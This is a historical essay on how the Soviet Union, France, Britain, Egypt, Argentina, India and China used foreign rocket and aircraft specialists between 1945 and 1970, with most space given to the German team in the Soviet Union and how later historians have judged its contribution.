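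In 1955 a government panel had to choose a rocket for the first American satellite. Von Braun's team offered a launcher based on the Redstone, which was already flying. The panel chose the Navy's Viking, partly because it had begun as a research vehicle and would not interfere with the missile programme, although it needed a stronger first stage and two new upper stages. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the comedian Bob Hope joked that "their German rocket scientists were better than our German rocket scientists". The Germans in the United States were better known than those in the Soviet Union, but for two years the government had turned down their offer to launch a satellite.

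## The Soviet use of German specialists, 1945 to 1953

The Soviet rocket effort could hardly have done without German specialists in 1945 and 1946. Soviet engineers then learned most of what the Germans knew, and the Soviet government never found a workable place for foreigners in a secret weapons programme. Soviet industry never built a missile to any of these specialists' designs. The last of them went home almost four years before Sputnik, and none took part in building the rocket that launched it.

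### Joint work in Germany

The Soviet teams in Thuringia hired Germans to help fill gaps in the missiles and drawings the teams had found. Chertok and Pilyugin ran the first joint establishment, the Institute RABE in Bleicherode, which worked mainly on guidance. At Lehesten, further south, other Soviet engineers took over the engine test stands and found more than fifty new combustion chambers in an underground store, all already tested. In *Challenge to Apollo*, the historian Siddiqi (2000) considers Lehesten one of the more successful parts of the early work in Germany.

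Chertok also recruited across the zonal border in a campaign called Operation Ost. The mayor of Bleicherode crossed the river Werra several times with offers for Germans in the American zone. Helmut Gröttrup, the guidance expert from Peenemünde, made at least two secret visits to discuss terms before he moved to the Soviet zone with his family in September 1945. The gyroscope specialist Kurt Magnus, the guidance engineer Johannes Hoch and the aerodynamics specialist Werner Albring also joined. Siddiqi says that none of the recruits had played a major role in developing the V-2, but he calls them indispensable to the Soviet engineers learning to build and test it.

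Some of this help was mundane. Many of the firms that had made V-2 parts were now in British or American territory, and Gröttrup's staff got components out of the western zones by trading food, tobacco and alcohol.

The Soviet team was also still coming together. Sergei Korolev had been arrested in 1938 during Stalin's purges and had spent years in a labour camp and in prison design offices. His proposals for a long-range missile, the latest dated June 1945, had not interested the aviation ministry. General Lev Gaydukov, who came to head the Soviet missile work in Germany, gave Stalin a list of imprisoned engineers he wanted, including Korolev and the engine designer Valentin Glushko. Both men arrived in September. Almost all the later chief designers of the Soviet space programme worked in Germany in these months, and many first met there.

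In March 1946 Gaydukov merged the scattered groups into the Institute Nordhausen and made Korolev its chief engineer. One division restored the drawings, another tested engines, a third assembled missiles at Kleinbodungen, and a group of launch specialists worked out how to fire them. Gröttrup had his own bureau, whose first job was to write a history of the V-2's development, but Chertok also told him to start on proposals for longer-range missiles. The Germans called the Kleinbodungen plant the Zentralwerke, and the name later covered the whole complex. By the summer the complex employed 6,000 to 7,000 Germans, most of them presumably workers and technicians with no special knowledge of rockets.

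A graduate engineer received sixty eggs, five pounds of butter and twelve pounds of meat every two weeks, at a time when most Germans were hungry. The German historian Manfred Bornemann, quoted by Chertok, describes relations as exceptionally friendly but says that distrust grew on both sides. The Soviet engineers feared hidden sabotage, and the Germans worried about what would happen to them once the Russians understood everything. Even before any of them were deported, the Germans became reluctant to share their knowledge, according to Harrison, because it was all they had to bargain with.

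Even so, Mick judges in *Serving Two Dictators* that in 1946 the rocket specialists in the Soviet zone had better working conditions than those working for the Americans or British, and that Gröttrup had more influence over his work than von Braun, his former chief. The Soviet leadership wanted missiles and was paying for them, while the US Army was keeping its Germans occupied with captured V-2s.

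### The decree of 13 May 1946

No ministry sponsored the Soviet missile effort during its first year. Gaydukov offered it to the aviation minister, who preferred rocket-powered aircraft and tried to call his engineers home. The minister for ammunition was interested, but Stalin moved him to the atomic bomb project. That left Dmitry Ustinov, the 37-year-old minister of armaments, who sent a deputy to look at the work in Germany and then asked Stalin to assign the missile effort to his ministry.

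In a decree of 13 May 1946, Stalin put a special committee in charge of missiles, as he had already done for the atomic bomb, and told Ustinov's ministry to reproduce the V-2 from Soviet materials by 1948. Other ministries were to supply the engines, gyroscopes, guidance systems, fuel and launch equipment. An artillery factory at Kaliningrad, just outside Moscow, housed a new research institute, NII-88. No agency could recall its staff from missile work. On 9 August Ustinov named Korolev chief designer of long-range missiles.

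The decree also called for Soviet specialists to work alongside each of the Germans in Germany and learn their skills. The government set aside 70 million marks and $2 million for supplies and equipment. But the decree required the work to move to the Soviet Union by the end of the year, with housing for several hundred Germans ready by 15 October. The committee hid the planned move from the Germans and from many of the Soviet engineers.

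### Osoaviakhim

On 21 October 1946 Gröttrup and other leading Germans attended a meeting about improvements to the V-2, followed by a party. At four the next morning Soviet troops began loading German specialists and their families onto trains across the Soviet zone. The notice they received promised a five-year contract and soldiers to help move their furniture. General Ivan Serov of the security police directed the operation, code-named Osoaviakhim.

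Harrison could not establish the exact motive for the deportation. He suggests that secrets were hard to keep in Bleicherode, where the staff lived on both sides of the border, and that joint weapons work in the eastern zone had become embarrassing while Moscow was demanding the disarmament of the western zones. Some Soviet engineers disliked the plan. Korolev reportedly said that "we must have a little more self-respect". Mick reports that most of the Germans saw the deportation as a breach of contract, and that even those who had been willing to go took it as an insult.

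Head counts differ because authors count different groups. The historian Matthias Uhl gives 2,552 specialists and 4,008 relatives, or about 6,500 people, close to Siddiqi's figure of about 6,000 Germans. Mick estimates that some 2,300 specialists were on the trains that night and that about 3,000 came between 1945 and 1947, including atomic scientists who had left earlier. Harrison gives 3,000 to 3,500 for the October deportation alone, which looks too high. The best figure for the operation is therefore about 2,500 specialists, most of them probably from the aircraft industry.

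About 300 of the 2,500 specialists knew something about rockets. Of those, some 200 came from the Zentralwerke and around 150 worked for NII-88, so all three numbers appear as the size of "the German rocket team" in different accounts. By any of these counts, the Soviet Union had more German rocket specialists than the 127 in von Braun's original group, but far fewer senior ones.

### NII-88 and the island

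The trains reached Moscow on 28 October. Some of the rocket specialists settled near NII-88, and a small group of engine experts went to Glushko's design bureau. Others went straight to a branch of NII-88 on Gorodomlya, an island in Lake Seliger about 240 km north-west of Moscow. They were told to advise on the Soviet copy of the V-2, improve its engine, help lay out production rooms and design a new engine with four times the thrust.

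The Soviet government paid the German specialists well. A German with a doctorate earned 6,000 roubles a month, as much as Korolev and more than twice as much as Korolev's deputy, Vasily Mishin. Gröttrup had a six-room villa and a BMW with a driver. Most of the Soviet staff lived in crowded barracks or tents, drew their plans on packing cases and worked under leaking roofs. In all, 1,832 people left the institute in 1946. Ustinov's ministry clearly considered the Germans important at first.

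The main task was the R-1, a Soviet-made V-2 with a redesigned tail and instrument section. Korolev thought it a waste of time and wanted to go directly to a longer-range missile. He correctly warned the special committee that making an R-1 would take more than substituting Soviet materials for German ones. By the end of the war the Soviet Union had the engineers to understand a V-2 but lacked much of the industry needed to make one. Advanced metallurgy had to start almost from nothing. Factories had to learn to produce large sheets of special steels and light alloys, new cables, relays and sensors, and equipment to store and move liquid oxygen. Suitable rubbers and plastics for seals and insulation were scarce, and engineers sometimes searched their own belongings for springs and screws. In all, 35 research institutes and 18 factories worked on the missile.

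The specialists could explain why a component needed a particular material, but they could not supply the mill to make it. Harrison cites the German historian Ulrich Albrecht, who found that the Soviet Union usually needed a major research effort to adapt an imported technology, and that copying without adaptation usually failed.

### From captured missiles to the R-1

The first test was to fire V-2s built from what the Soviet teams had brought back. Workers at Kleinbodungen had assembled some, and NII-88 had assembled others from mostly German parts. In autumn 1947 about 2,200 people gathered at Kapustin Yar, a new range in the steppe south-east of Stalingrad. Gröttrup, Magnus and Hoch were among the 13 Germans who came to advise.

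On 18 October the first missile flew the intended distance, 207 km, but came down 30 km to the left of its target. Ustinov, not yet aware of the error, danced with Korolev. Two days later the second missile veered sharply left and disappeared into cloud. Someone joked over the loudspeakers that it had fallen on Saratov, a large city, and Serov seriously asked whether it had. It had landed about 180 km from its target.

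Ustinov then called in the Germans. Siddiqi credits Magnus and Hoch with a leading part in finding the cause. By the usual account, the engine's vibration added electrical noise to the gyroscope signals, which made the missile steer wrongly, and the two men fixed the fault with a filter that passed only the true steering signals. A V-2 that seemed sound on the ground could therefore go badly wrong in flight, and explaining why took a thorough understanding of gyroscopes and electronics. The tests went on until 13 November. Of the eleven missiles fired, five reached the target, about the same share as in German wartime use.

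Soviet engineers fired the R-1 in the next test series, in autumn 1948, with no Germans present. The first missile to leave the pad, on 17 September, turned 51 degrees off course and crashed 10 km away. The first success came on 10 October, six years after the first successful V-2 flight. Twelve missiles flew in all. Harrison reports that seven reached the target, while Siddiqi reports that nine achieved roughly the right range but only one landed inside the 16 by 8 km target area. The two may be using different definitions of a hit. The artillery marshal who would have to use the weapon was unhappy with it.

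A second series of 20 in autumn 1949 went much better. Siddiqi counts 17 on target, though he notes that another authoritative account gives only nine. The Soviet armed forces formally adopted the R-1 on 28 November 1950, a little over six years after Germany began firing the V-2 at London. The lag was thus about six years, whether measured between first flights or between entries into service. Even after the Soviet Union had all four carriers of the technology in some form, it took more than five years to bring the missile into service.

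### Why the German designs stayed on paper

In June 1947 Gröttrup proposed a successor to the V-2 called the G-1, with a range of 600 km, the same as Korolev's R-2. In both designs the warhead separated in flight, so the body of the missile did not have to survive the fall through the atmosphere and could be lighter. Gröttrup went further than Korolev by using the walls of both propellant tanks as the missile's outer structure, whereas Korolev did this with only one tank. He also planned to drive the pumps with gas from the combustion chamber, which would save about 180 kg, and to keep much of the guidance equipment on the ground, steering the missile by radio beam.

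Gröttrup presented the G-1 to NII-88's technical council in September. Korolev stayed away, but Mishin argued that the R-2 could be ready soon with existing technology, while the G-1 would need radical changes to the country's factories and test facilities. Mishin had helped to design the R-2, so he had a stake in the decision. His argument was still a good one, because Soviet industry was having so much trouble with a plain copy of the V-2. The council asked for a fuller plan. In December 1948 Gröttrup presented a version with a range of 810 km and better accuracy. The council declined to build it but let the work continue.

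The Germans went on to design larger missiles at the ministry's request:

| Design | Period | Planned range | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-1 (R-10) | 1947–49 | 600 km, later 810 km | Detachable warhead, radio-beam guidance |
| G-2 (R-12) | 1948–49 | 2,500 km | Three engines, two of them dropped in flight |
| G-1M (R-13) | 1949 | 1,100 km | G-1 body with improved V-2-type engine |
| G-3 | 1949–50 | 8,000–10,000 km | Initial studies only |
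| G-4 (R-14) | 1949–50 | 3,000 km | Cone-shaped, no fins, one engine of 100 tonnes thrust |
| G-5 (R-15) | 1949–50 | 3,000 km | Winged missile on a rocket booster |

None of these went into production. The best-known reason is Korolev's opposition. He had spent six years in prison and come out to find that the Germans had built what he had only imagined, and he did not intend to work under them. Chertok, whose memoirs Siddiqi draws on, thought Korolev's resistance to the G-1 was more personal than technical. Glushko was equally unenthusiastic about the engine experts assigned to him.

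Soviet ministries normally settled such rivalries by letting competing design teams build prototypes and then choosing between them, but Harrison points out that long-range missiles were too expensive for this. Ustinov could not pay for both the R-2 and the G-1. He also could not put Korolev under Gröttrup, and Korolev would have refused to use Gröttrup's group if Ustinov had put it under him. The Soviet authorities held German aircraft designers under similar conditions, yet several of their prototypes flew, so captivity alone does not explain why the German rocket designs were never built.

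Secrecy kept the German specialists and Soviet engineers apart. In the first half of 1948 almost all the Germans left the Moscow area for Gorodomlya, and in March 1950 the ministry cut off their access to classified papers. The less they knew, the less they could reveal if they ever went home. Harrison compares the Soviet engineers to an interrogator who knows less than the witness and may reveal more by asking a question than he learns from the answer. But secrecy also made it harder for the Germans to help, because they did not know what the Soviet engineers were building. When the R-2 failed repeatedly in tests in late 1950, Pilyugin built an electronic simulator of its steering. Siddiqi says the simulator was based directly on Hoch's work, but Hoch did not know that the tests were taking place.

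The specialists put in less effort over time. At first many believed they would go home sooner if they finished the work quickly, but when they finished it they received bonuses and new assignments. Mick found that some of the staff on Gorodomlya had begun to hold back their effort by 1947 and 1948, and that after 1949 many leading German scientists in the Soviet Union refused new responsibilities and tried to become a burden to their employers. Specialists with original ideas were likely to stay longer. Magnus later described his life there as a "Gulag-de-luxe".

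Harrison also blames the destruction of the teamwork that had built the V-2. Ministries competed for individual Germans, unequal privileges divided them, and nobody trusted a colleague who might be informing. However, Mick describes German groups across Soviet industry that stayed close-knit for years, elected representatives, ran mutual-aid funds and shunned anyone who sided with the management. They kept their solidarity but used it to try to get home. Von Braun also worked hard to hold his group together, but his people had a future in the United States and eventually a rocket to build.

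### The return home

In August 1950 the Soviet government decided to send the rocket specialists back to Germany. Groups left Gorodomlya in December 1951 and June 1952, and Gröttrup left with the last group in November 1953. By then most of the specialists had been spending their time on sport, gardening and reading. The security police could keep outspoken critics for up to two years longer than the rest.

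American intelligence officers questioned Gröttrup at length in Hamburg and offered him work on the US Army's missile programme. He turned it down because his wife Irmgard refused to leave Germany again. Siddiqi reports that the Americans were not pleased.

Gröttrup and his colleagues could describe NII-88, Gorodomlya island and their own designs. A CIA study of the institute from March 1960 covers the G-1 and G-2 and the Germans' loss of access to secret papers, and much of this information must have come from people who had been there. The Germans knew far less about the Soviet missiles. They had watched the V-2 firings of 1947 but no R-1 launch, and Gröttrup had been without classified material for more than three and a half years when he left. An analyst could also easily mistake a German study for a Soviet plan.

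The questions the Soviets asked the Germans were sometimes more revealing than what the Germans had seen. In April 1949 Ustinov visited Gorodomlya and asked for a missile that could carry a three-tonne warhead 3,000 km. Korolev was then designing the R-3 to the same specification. Anyone who later asked Gröttrup about the G-4 could therefore learn what the Soviet leadership had wanted in 1949, as Harrison's comparison with the interrogator would suggest.

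### The dispute over credit

Soviet historians rarely mentioned the Germans, while the Western popular press often treated early Soviet successes as German work. Some of this disagreement has continued since the Cold War because the participants and their biographers still care who gets the credit.

In *Rockets and People*, Chertok recounts how Korolev's team quickly outgrew the German technology. He maintained that the R-7, the intercontinental missile that launched Sputnik, bore no trace of it. Yet a series of Moscow newspaper articles based on his recollections, published in 1992, had a title that attributed German origins to Soviet rocket triumphs. Both can be true if the Germans mattered only in the early years.

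The German-born writer Willy Ley went further and said that the Germans had built nothing for the Russians and had not supervised the firings. He was broadly right about the R-1 and later missiles, but wrong about 1946 and 1947, when Germans at Kleinbodungen assembled some of the missiles fired at Kapustin Yar and German advisers attended the launches.

Olaf Przybilski, a German historian of rocketry, argues that the Germans had a large and lasting influence, especially on engines, and points to similarities between the Gorodomlya studies and later Soviet rockets. Soviet engineers could have borrowed from the studies, since they certainly saw them and some young engineers trained on the island in 1951. But similarity is weak evidence of borrowing, because engineers who face the same problem often arrive at similar answers. The American Atlas dropped two of its engines in flight much as the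 G-2 would have done, and Convair had not copied the idea from Gorodomlya. Hoch's simulator is better evidence because the connection is specific, but it is only one case.

Siddiqi separates the influence of German technology from that of German people. He thinks the Soviet Union might have struggled for years without the V-2 to learn from. He calls the specialists an essential catalyst in 1945 and 1946, when they helped restore production and pass on what Peenemünde had achieved, but rates their influence after 1947 as marginal. The CIA similarly concluded in 1960 that the Germans had saved the Soviet Union a good deal of time, but that it could eventually have done the work alone. This account fits the evidence best, since it explains both why Ustinov paid the Germans so well in 1946 and why nobody needed them at the R-1 trials in 1948.

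### Was proof worth more than people?

Harrison puts proof first and the specialists last, mainly because the Soviet Union already had rocket engineers, and the later history of the R-2 supports him. Korolev's team designed it without taking direction from the Germans, and by 1957 the Soviet Union had flown an intercontinental missile before the United States, which had the better German group. (Harrison dates the first successful R-2 tests to May and June 1949. According to Siddiqi, those flights used a modified R-1, and the first twelve full R-2s, fired in late 1950, all failed to meet their main objectives. The Soviet engineers outgrew the V-2 somewhat later than Harrison thought.)

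There is a strong case that the Germans' most important contribution was proof that a long-range rocket could work, but that proof mattered more to the government than to the engineers. Korolev was already proposing long-range missiles of his own design but could not get them funded. The CIA study concluded that the German success led Stalin to commit resources on a large scale. Proof did not have that effect everywhere. The American government had seen the same rocket but let von Braun's group wait five years for a major project, and the Soviet aviation minister still wanted rocket aircraft after seeing it.

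The value of documents is harder to separate from that of people. The Soviet teams needed the Germans in 1945 partly because the Americans had taken most of the papers. With a full set of drawings and test records, they would have needed fewer explanations from the Germans, and nobody would have had to trade cigarettes for parts if the stock had been complete. The value of each source of knowledge therefore depended on which others were missing, so no fixed ranking can describe it accurately.

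Harrison's second reason for ranking the specialists last is that the Soviet Union used them badly. If so, his ranking reflects only what they actually contributed, and they might have contributed considerably more if they had been treated better. It is impossible to say how much more, but the missing help cannot have been decisive, given how quickly Korolev's team moved ahead after 1950.

Harrison's ranking is weakest on guidance. In their own study of the captured technology, Soviet engineers admitted that they had much to learn about guidance, while they were fairly critical of the V-2's frame and tanks. The Germans also made their clearest contributions in guidance, through their work on the fault at Kapustin Yar and the simulator for the R-2. Harrison's reasoning holds up better than his ranking, because the specialists were worth most in the field where the Soviet Union had the fewest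 of its own.

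## The same expertise in other countries, 1945 to 1970

The United States and the Soviet Union had the largest missile budgets in the world, so their experience is a poor guide to how much German experts could help a country with less money or industry. France, Britain and Egypt hired engineers from the same German rocket programme, and Argentina and then India hired the same German aircraft designer. China got its experts from the United States and the Soviet Union.

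### The firings at Cuxhaven

Britain had an early chance to build a team. In May 1945 Joan Bernard, an officer in the women's branch of the British Army, suggested that Germans should assemble and fire V-2s under British supervision. London agreed, partly because the Germans needed to demonstrate the procedure before they lost the skill. The exercise, called Operation Backfire, took place near Cuxhaven on the North Sea coast (Becklake 1993, *German Engineers*). About 600 Germans took part, but only some 215 knew the missile: 130 soldiers who had fired it during the war and 85 scientists and engineers, mostly from Peenemünde. The British kept these two groups apart to check each group's answers against the other's.

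Most of the V-2s that the British had collected lacked vital parts, mainly from the guidance and control systems. Search parties visited old V-2 sites across Germany and found enough parts for eight complete missiles. The crews fired three of them into the North Sea in October 1945, with varying success, and the War Office published a five-volume report. Although Britain now had missiles, documents and people who could explain both, Becklake calls the exercise a dead end for British rocketry, because the team broke up and Britain had no large rocket for it to work on.

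Becklake (2006) reports in *German rocket engineers in Britain* that about 50 German engineers stayed at Cuxhaven over the winter with little to do and no firm offer of work in Britain. The British released them on 1 May 1946. The French government wanted the strongest possible team of former V-2 engineers. When representatives of the group went to Paris, French officials settled everything in three days and prepared contracts for 50 people.

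On 10 May the British Ministry of Supply announced its own contracts for 15 engineers. By then at least six of them had joined the French and one had joined the Soviets. Two others refused, and the ministry could not immediately find another two. Four came to Britain, including two who had signed with the French and then changed their minds.

Karl-Heinz Bringer, one of the six who went to France, had led a group working on the V-2's engine. Deuker (2010), in *Inauguration de la rue Karl-Heinz Bringer*, a speech at the naming of a street after Bringer, says that Bringer also had a British offer but found the French terms less restrictive. Britain and France were therefore recruiting from the same group in the same few weeks, which makes them easier to compare than most other host countries.

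### France

The French army put its recruits in a new laboratory at Vernon, between Paris and Rouen. Deuker estimates that there were about 75 of them, while other counts are closer to 90. The army also employed more than 30 aerodynamics specialists at Emmendingen, in south-west Germany, where they designed a wind tunnel for Vernon. O'Reagan describes a similar civilian French policy of leaving German researchers where they were.

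France already had some rocket expertise of its own. Jean-Jacques Barré, a French engineer, had secretly developed a rocket that burned petrol and liquid oxygen under the Vichy government in 1941, and he later worked on a larger one at Vernon. But the industry was poor and its rocket work was scattered. The army, air force and navy each ran their own missile programmes, according to *Comment la France est devenue une puissance spatiale*, an article from AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans.

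The French first planned to rebuild V-2s. Firms in France and in the French zone of Germany had made many of the original parts, and the French found about three-quarters of what they needed for thirty missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union refused to supply the rest, so the engineers at Vernon could not put a V-2 together, even though they knew the missile well.

They turned to a rocket of their own, project 4212, which was to be the size of a V-2 with a 40-tonne-thrust engine. The most ambitious version would have had a range of 3,600 km. The government had little interest in paying for it and cancelled it. *50 Years of Rocket Propulsion in Vernon* (Rothmund, 1997) dates the cancellation to 1949.

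That left Véronique, a small rocket for research in the upper atmosphere. It resembled the Wasserfall, an anti-aircraft missile from Peenemünde. In its 1952 form it was 6.5 metres long and could carry 60 kg to a height of 65 km. It burned nitric acid and turpentine, and gas pressure in the tanks pushed them into the engine, whereas the V-2 had used a turbopump. A pressure-fed engine is simpler and cheaper, but its tanks have to withstand the full pressure, so they become too heavy as the rocket gets bigger. For about twenty years, people who had worked on the first large turbopump engine built rockets without turbopumps, and these rockets were very reliable. Bringer said in 1970 that Véronique's engine had worked on all 79 of its flights.

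The money came after 1958, when Charles de Gaulle returned to power. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Rocket development program in France (1941-1979)*, he committed France to technological independence from the United States, including in rockets and nuclear weapons. The French space agency, CNES, began work in 1962. On 26 November 1965 the Diamant rocket put a French satellite into orbit, making France the third country to launch one itself. Its first stage had a larger pressure-fed engine from Vernon, and its upper stages burned solid fuel. Ten of Diamant's twelve flights succeeded (CNES, 2014).

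The later Diamant B, with 35 tonnes of thrust, reached the limit of pressure feeding. Engineers at Vernon then designed an engine with a simple turbopump driven by gas from burning the rocket's own propellants. Rothmund dates the start of this work to after 1965, and *The Viking engine*, from the German space agency DLR, gives a similar date. Deuker says that Bringer took on the turbopump in 1968. The engine became the Viking, which powered the first two stages of the European Ariane launcher from its first flight on 24 December 1979 until 2003. The Vernon factory and its successors built more than a thousand Viking engines.

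Deuker's speech was a tribute, and it probably gives Bringer more credit than one engineer in a large laboratory earned. It also repeats Bringer's false boast that his engine never caused an Ariane failure. The second Ariane was lost in May 1980 because combustion became unstable in one of its Viking engines, the same kind of problem that had stopped the Germans from perfecting the single-injector V-2 engine. But Ariane's engines did develop from the work at Peenemünde, and Bringer contributed to that development until he retired in 1976.

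According to AeroVFR's book review *Quand la France recrutait des scientifiques nazis…* (2025), the Germans helped France make up five to ten years of lost ground in astronautics and other fields. That may be about right for knowledge, but France ordered no large rocket from 1949 to 1958, so it had little immediate use for the time saved. Its first strategic nuclear missiles, operational in 1971, burned solid fuel and owed much less to the work at Vernon.

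### Britain

Becklake found 39 German rocket specialists on a British list from January 1948. Six of them worked at Barrow-in-Furness on submarines that ran on hydrogen peroxide, and the other 33 worked on rockets and missiles at three government sites. Few had worked on the V-2. Many came from the Walterwerke, a company in Kiel that made hydrogen peroxide engines for aircraft and submarines. At least a third of all the recruits were assistants or draughtsmen. Four were more accomplished, including Walter Riedel, whom von Braun admired, and Johannes Schmidt, who had led work on the engine of a German rocket fighter. Schmidt and two British technicians died in November 1947 when a German rocket unit exploded on a test stand.

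Britain distributed the German engineers singly or in small groups and gave them separate problems, such as pumps or heat transfer. Managers at Farnborough, the main aircraft research establishment, avoided working closely with them for years. The British companies that began rocket work in 1946 and 1947 had almost no direct contact with the Germans and acquired what they knew of German work second-hand.

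A former head of Farnborough's space department told Becklake that "it did not matter whether the Germans were there or not". Becklake mostly agrees, except on hydrogen peroxide, where he thinks the Walterwerke engineers saved Britain at least 18 months of research. Their work at Westcott, the rocket engine site, led to the engines of the Black Knight test rocket and then of Black Arrow. Black Arrow launched a British satellite in 1971, after the government had cancelled the programme.

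Soviet engineers had learned most from the Germans about guidance, a field in which Britain wasted an opportunity. Johannes Gievers, the development director of a German gyroscope firm, came to an Admiralty laboratory with ten former colleagues. The Admiralty's compass experts were unenthusiastic, and the team returned to Germany in 1950.

Becklake gives several reasons for the small results: the quality of the recruits, their dispersal, a British preference for doing things the British way, and above all a lack of ambition for anything beyond defensive missiles. Farnborough's aircraft work suggests that he is right to put ambition first. Under the same government, Farnborough also hired German aerodynamics specialists, at a time when Britain had a large aircraft industry and was paying for new designs. Dietrich Küchemann and two German colleagues played a leading part in designing Concorde,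 the supersonic airliner, and in 1966 Küchemann became head of Farnborough's aeronautics department. The aerodynamics recruits were also more distinguished on average, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of money, but it does show that British officials could use German experts well when they had work for them.

In the mid-1950s Britain decided to build a long-range missile, Blue Streak, and Rolls-Royce made its engines under licence from the American company Rocketdyne. Britain had fired V-2s at Cuxhaven ten years earlier, but it was now buying V-2 technology that the United States had continued to develop.

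Becklake also wonders whether the German engineers made any long-term difference anywhere. If Britain, France and America had learned what they could and then sent the Germans home, as the Soviet Union did, local engineers would have taken over and the result might have been the same. This is easy to believe for Britain but harder for France, where Bringer was designing a new engine more than twenty years after he arrived, although nobody knows whether a French engineer would have designed one as good.

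### Egypt

Egypt got some of its expertise by way of France. Wolfgang Pilz had worked at Peenemünde and then at Vernon in France. Eugen Sänger had led a team of Germans for the French air ministry before taking over a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart. According to Daily Alert, a news digest, the two men offered in 1959 to develop long-range rockets for President Nasser's government, and by 1961 they had recruited 35 experienced Germans. *The missile development program*, a hobbyist's history on b14643.eu, reports that Pilz and two colleagues, Paul Goercke and Hans Kleinwächter, brought designs that drew on the V-2, the Wasserfall and early French rockets.

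Money and materials were short. NTI's *Egypt Missile Overview*, from an American non-proliferation group, describes a secret network of front companies in Europe that bought what the programme needed. By the end of 1961 Egypt had a research and production plant outside Cairo, Factory 333. In July 1962 Egypt made four test flights with two types of missile, which the Germans had developed from scratch in about two years. FAS's *Missile Programs* gives their planned ranges as 375 and 600 km and mentions a third type, meant to fly 1,000 km.

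The missiles could not be aimed. NTI calls their guidance "rudimentary, if not defunct". JTA's *Experts Say Egyptian Missiles Have Ultra Modern Guidance Systems*, a news agency report from the time, cites unnamed analysts who disagreed, but their evidence was weak. They inferred an advanced system from markings on the noses of missiles photographed in a 1963 parade. The same report mentions that Egypt had tried to buy 900 gyroscopes abroad, which suggests that it could not make its own. Soviet industry had also lacked the means to make them in 1945.

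Israel learned in 1962 that Egypt planned to build 900 missiles. In a talk announced by EUME (2024), a Berlin research programme, the historian Khaled Fahmy says that Israel saw an existential threat and used diplomatic pressure, sabotage and assassination to stop the project. Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, ran the campaign, usually called Operation Damocles (Riegler, 2016, *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahlen*). In autumn 1962, a man who bought parts for the programme disappeared in Munich, and parcel bombs badly injured Pilz's secretary and killed five people at Factory 333.

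Fear was only one reason some of the Germans left. Three went home disappointed with the project. JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* reports that about 125 of the 500 Germans in all the country's advanced weapons programmes planned to leave at the end of 1964 for better pay in West Germany, and that more than 120 others soon arrived. Senior Germans were harder to replace. JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts, Seeks to Replace Them* reports that when Pilz refused to renew his contract, a lawyer for the Germans confirmed that none of them still held a senior post in the missile programme.

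Accounts differ on how Egypt's missile programme ended. According to FAS, work on all three missiles stopped when the West German government ended the cooperation in 1966. According to a Middle East Quarterly review of a history by Sirrs, Nasser scrapped the programme after the missiles performed dismally in the 1967 war. The two accounts may describe stages of the same decline. In the early 1970s Egypt got complete missiles from the Soviet Union instead.

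It is unclear how much the Israeli attacks contributed to the failure. The guidance problem predated the attacks, which can only have made it harder to solve. Sirrs calls the Germans the programme's "center of gravity" because Egypt had so few rocket engineers of its own. By contrast, von Braun's departure from Huntsville in the 1960s would have hurt the American programme but not stopped it.

### Kurt Tank in Argentina and India

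Kurt Tank had designed the Fw 190, one of Germany's best wartime fighters. In 1947 he went to Argentina, where about 60 of his former colleagues joined him, and designed the Pulqui II, a jet fighter built around a Rolls-Royce engine. It first flew in June 1950. The Argentine factory built five prototypes, two of which crashed, killing their pilots, but it never began series production. Money had run short before the army overthrew President Perón in 1955, and the new government let Tank's contract lapse.

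Tank moved to India the next year with a smaller team of about 18 Germans. According to Logan, they and Indian engineers at the state aircraft company in Bangalore designed the HF-24 Marut as a joint team. It first flew in 1961, and the company built 147 of them. The aircraft was meant to fly at twice the speed of sound but never came close, because the British engine Tank had planned to use was never finished and India could not make one. India helped pay for a possible substitute, which a team under an Austrian engineer was developing in Egypt, until that project also ended in 1969.

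The same designer worked in both countries, so his ability cannot explain the difference. India was poorer than Argentina, but its government kept paying for more than a decade and had local engineers working beside the Germans from the beginning. Hiring an airframe designer did not give either country the engine industry it lacked.

### Qian Xuesen and the Soviet advisers in China

Qian Xuesen, spelled Hsue-Shen Tsien in older American sources, left China in the 1930s and earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 1939. During the war he helped develop the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 he visited Germany with his former supervisor, Theodore von Kármán, to assess its missile work, so he knew something about the V-2 as well as American rockets.

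In 1950 he asked to return to China. The American authorities suspected him of communist sympathies, refused, and impounded eight cases of his papers. Krige (2018) points out in *Representing the Life of an Outstanding Chinese Aeronautical Engineer* that the seizure order cited laws on neutrality, espionage and exports, because the cases held technical data, and did not mention communism. The United States was applying denial to its own former adviser, and it kept him under surveillance for five years. In 1955 it let him go in exchange for American prisoners from the Korean War.

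Qian had never built a large ballistic missile, and by 1955 he had been away from secret work for five years. His most valuable knowledge was more general. Krige, who studied a museum exhibition about him in Shanghai, describes how he introduced operations research and American planning methods to Chinese weapons work. One of these methods was PERT, a chart of all the tasks in a project and how they depend on one another, which the US Navy had used for the Polaris missile. Since PERT dates from the late 1950s, Qian must have learned it from publications after he left the United States. He was therefore useful to China partly because he could recognise what was valuable in foreign literature.

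In December 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to license the R-2 to China. The R-2 was Korolev's successor to the Soviet copy of the V-2 and had a range of 600 km. In August 1958 senior engineers from Korolev's bureau went to China with several of the missiles, so China now had a working example, the drawings, and engineers who had built it. Relations between the two governments then collapsed, and the advisers went home in August 1960.

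China is a clearer test than the German cases because the Soviet experts all left at about the same time, for political reasons unrelated to how well the work was going. While they were there, China had launched only small research rockets of its own. On 5 November 1960, three months after they left, it successfully launched a Chinese-made copy of the R-2.

The next missile, the larger DF-2, took longer. Chinese engineers designed it themselves, and it crashed on its first flight in March 1962. The engineers had not properly allowed for how a longer body flexes in flight and disrupts the steering. They redesigned the missile, tested more on the ground, and flew it successfully in June 1964. An improved version with a range of about 1,500 km followed in November 1965. In October 1966 one carried a live nuclear warhead to a target in western China, and in April 1970 a Chinese rocket launched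 a satellite.

The same steps in the Soviet programme give a rough measure of China's catch-up lag:

| First success | Soviet Union | China | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-2 missile | July 1951 | November 1960 | 9 years 4 months |
| Missile with a live nuclear warhead | February 1956 | October 1966 | 10 years 8 months |
| Satellite | October 1957 | April 1970 | 12 years 6 months |

China kept advancing without the advisers, but its lag grew by about three years. Their absence may be part of the reason, but a famine and the start of the Cultural Revolution came in the same decade, and either alone could have caused the delay.

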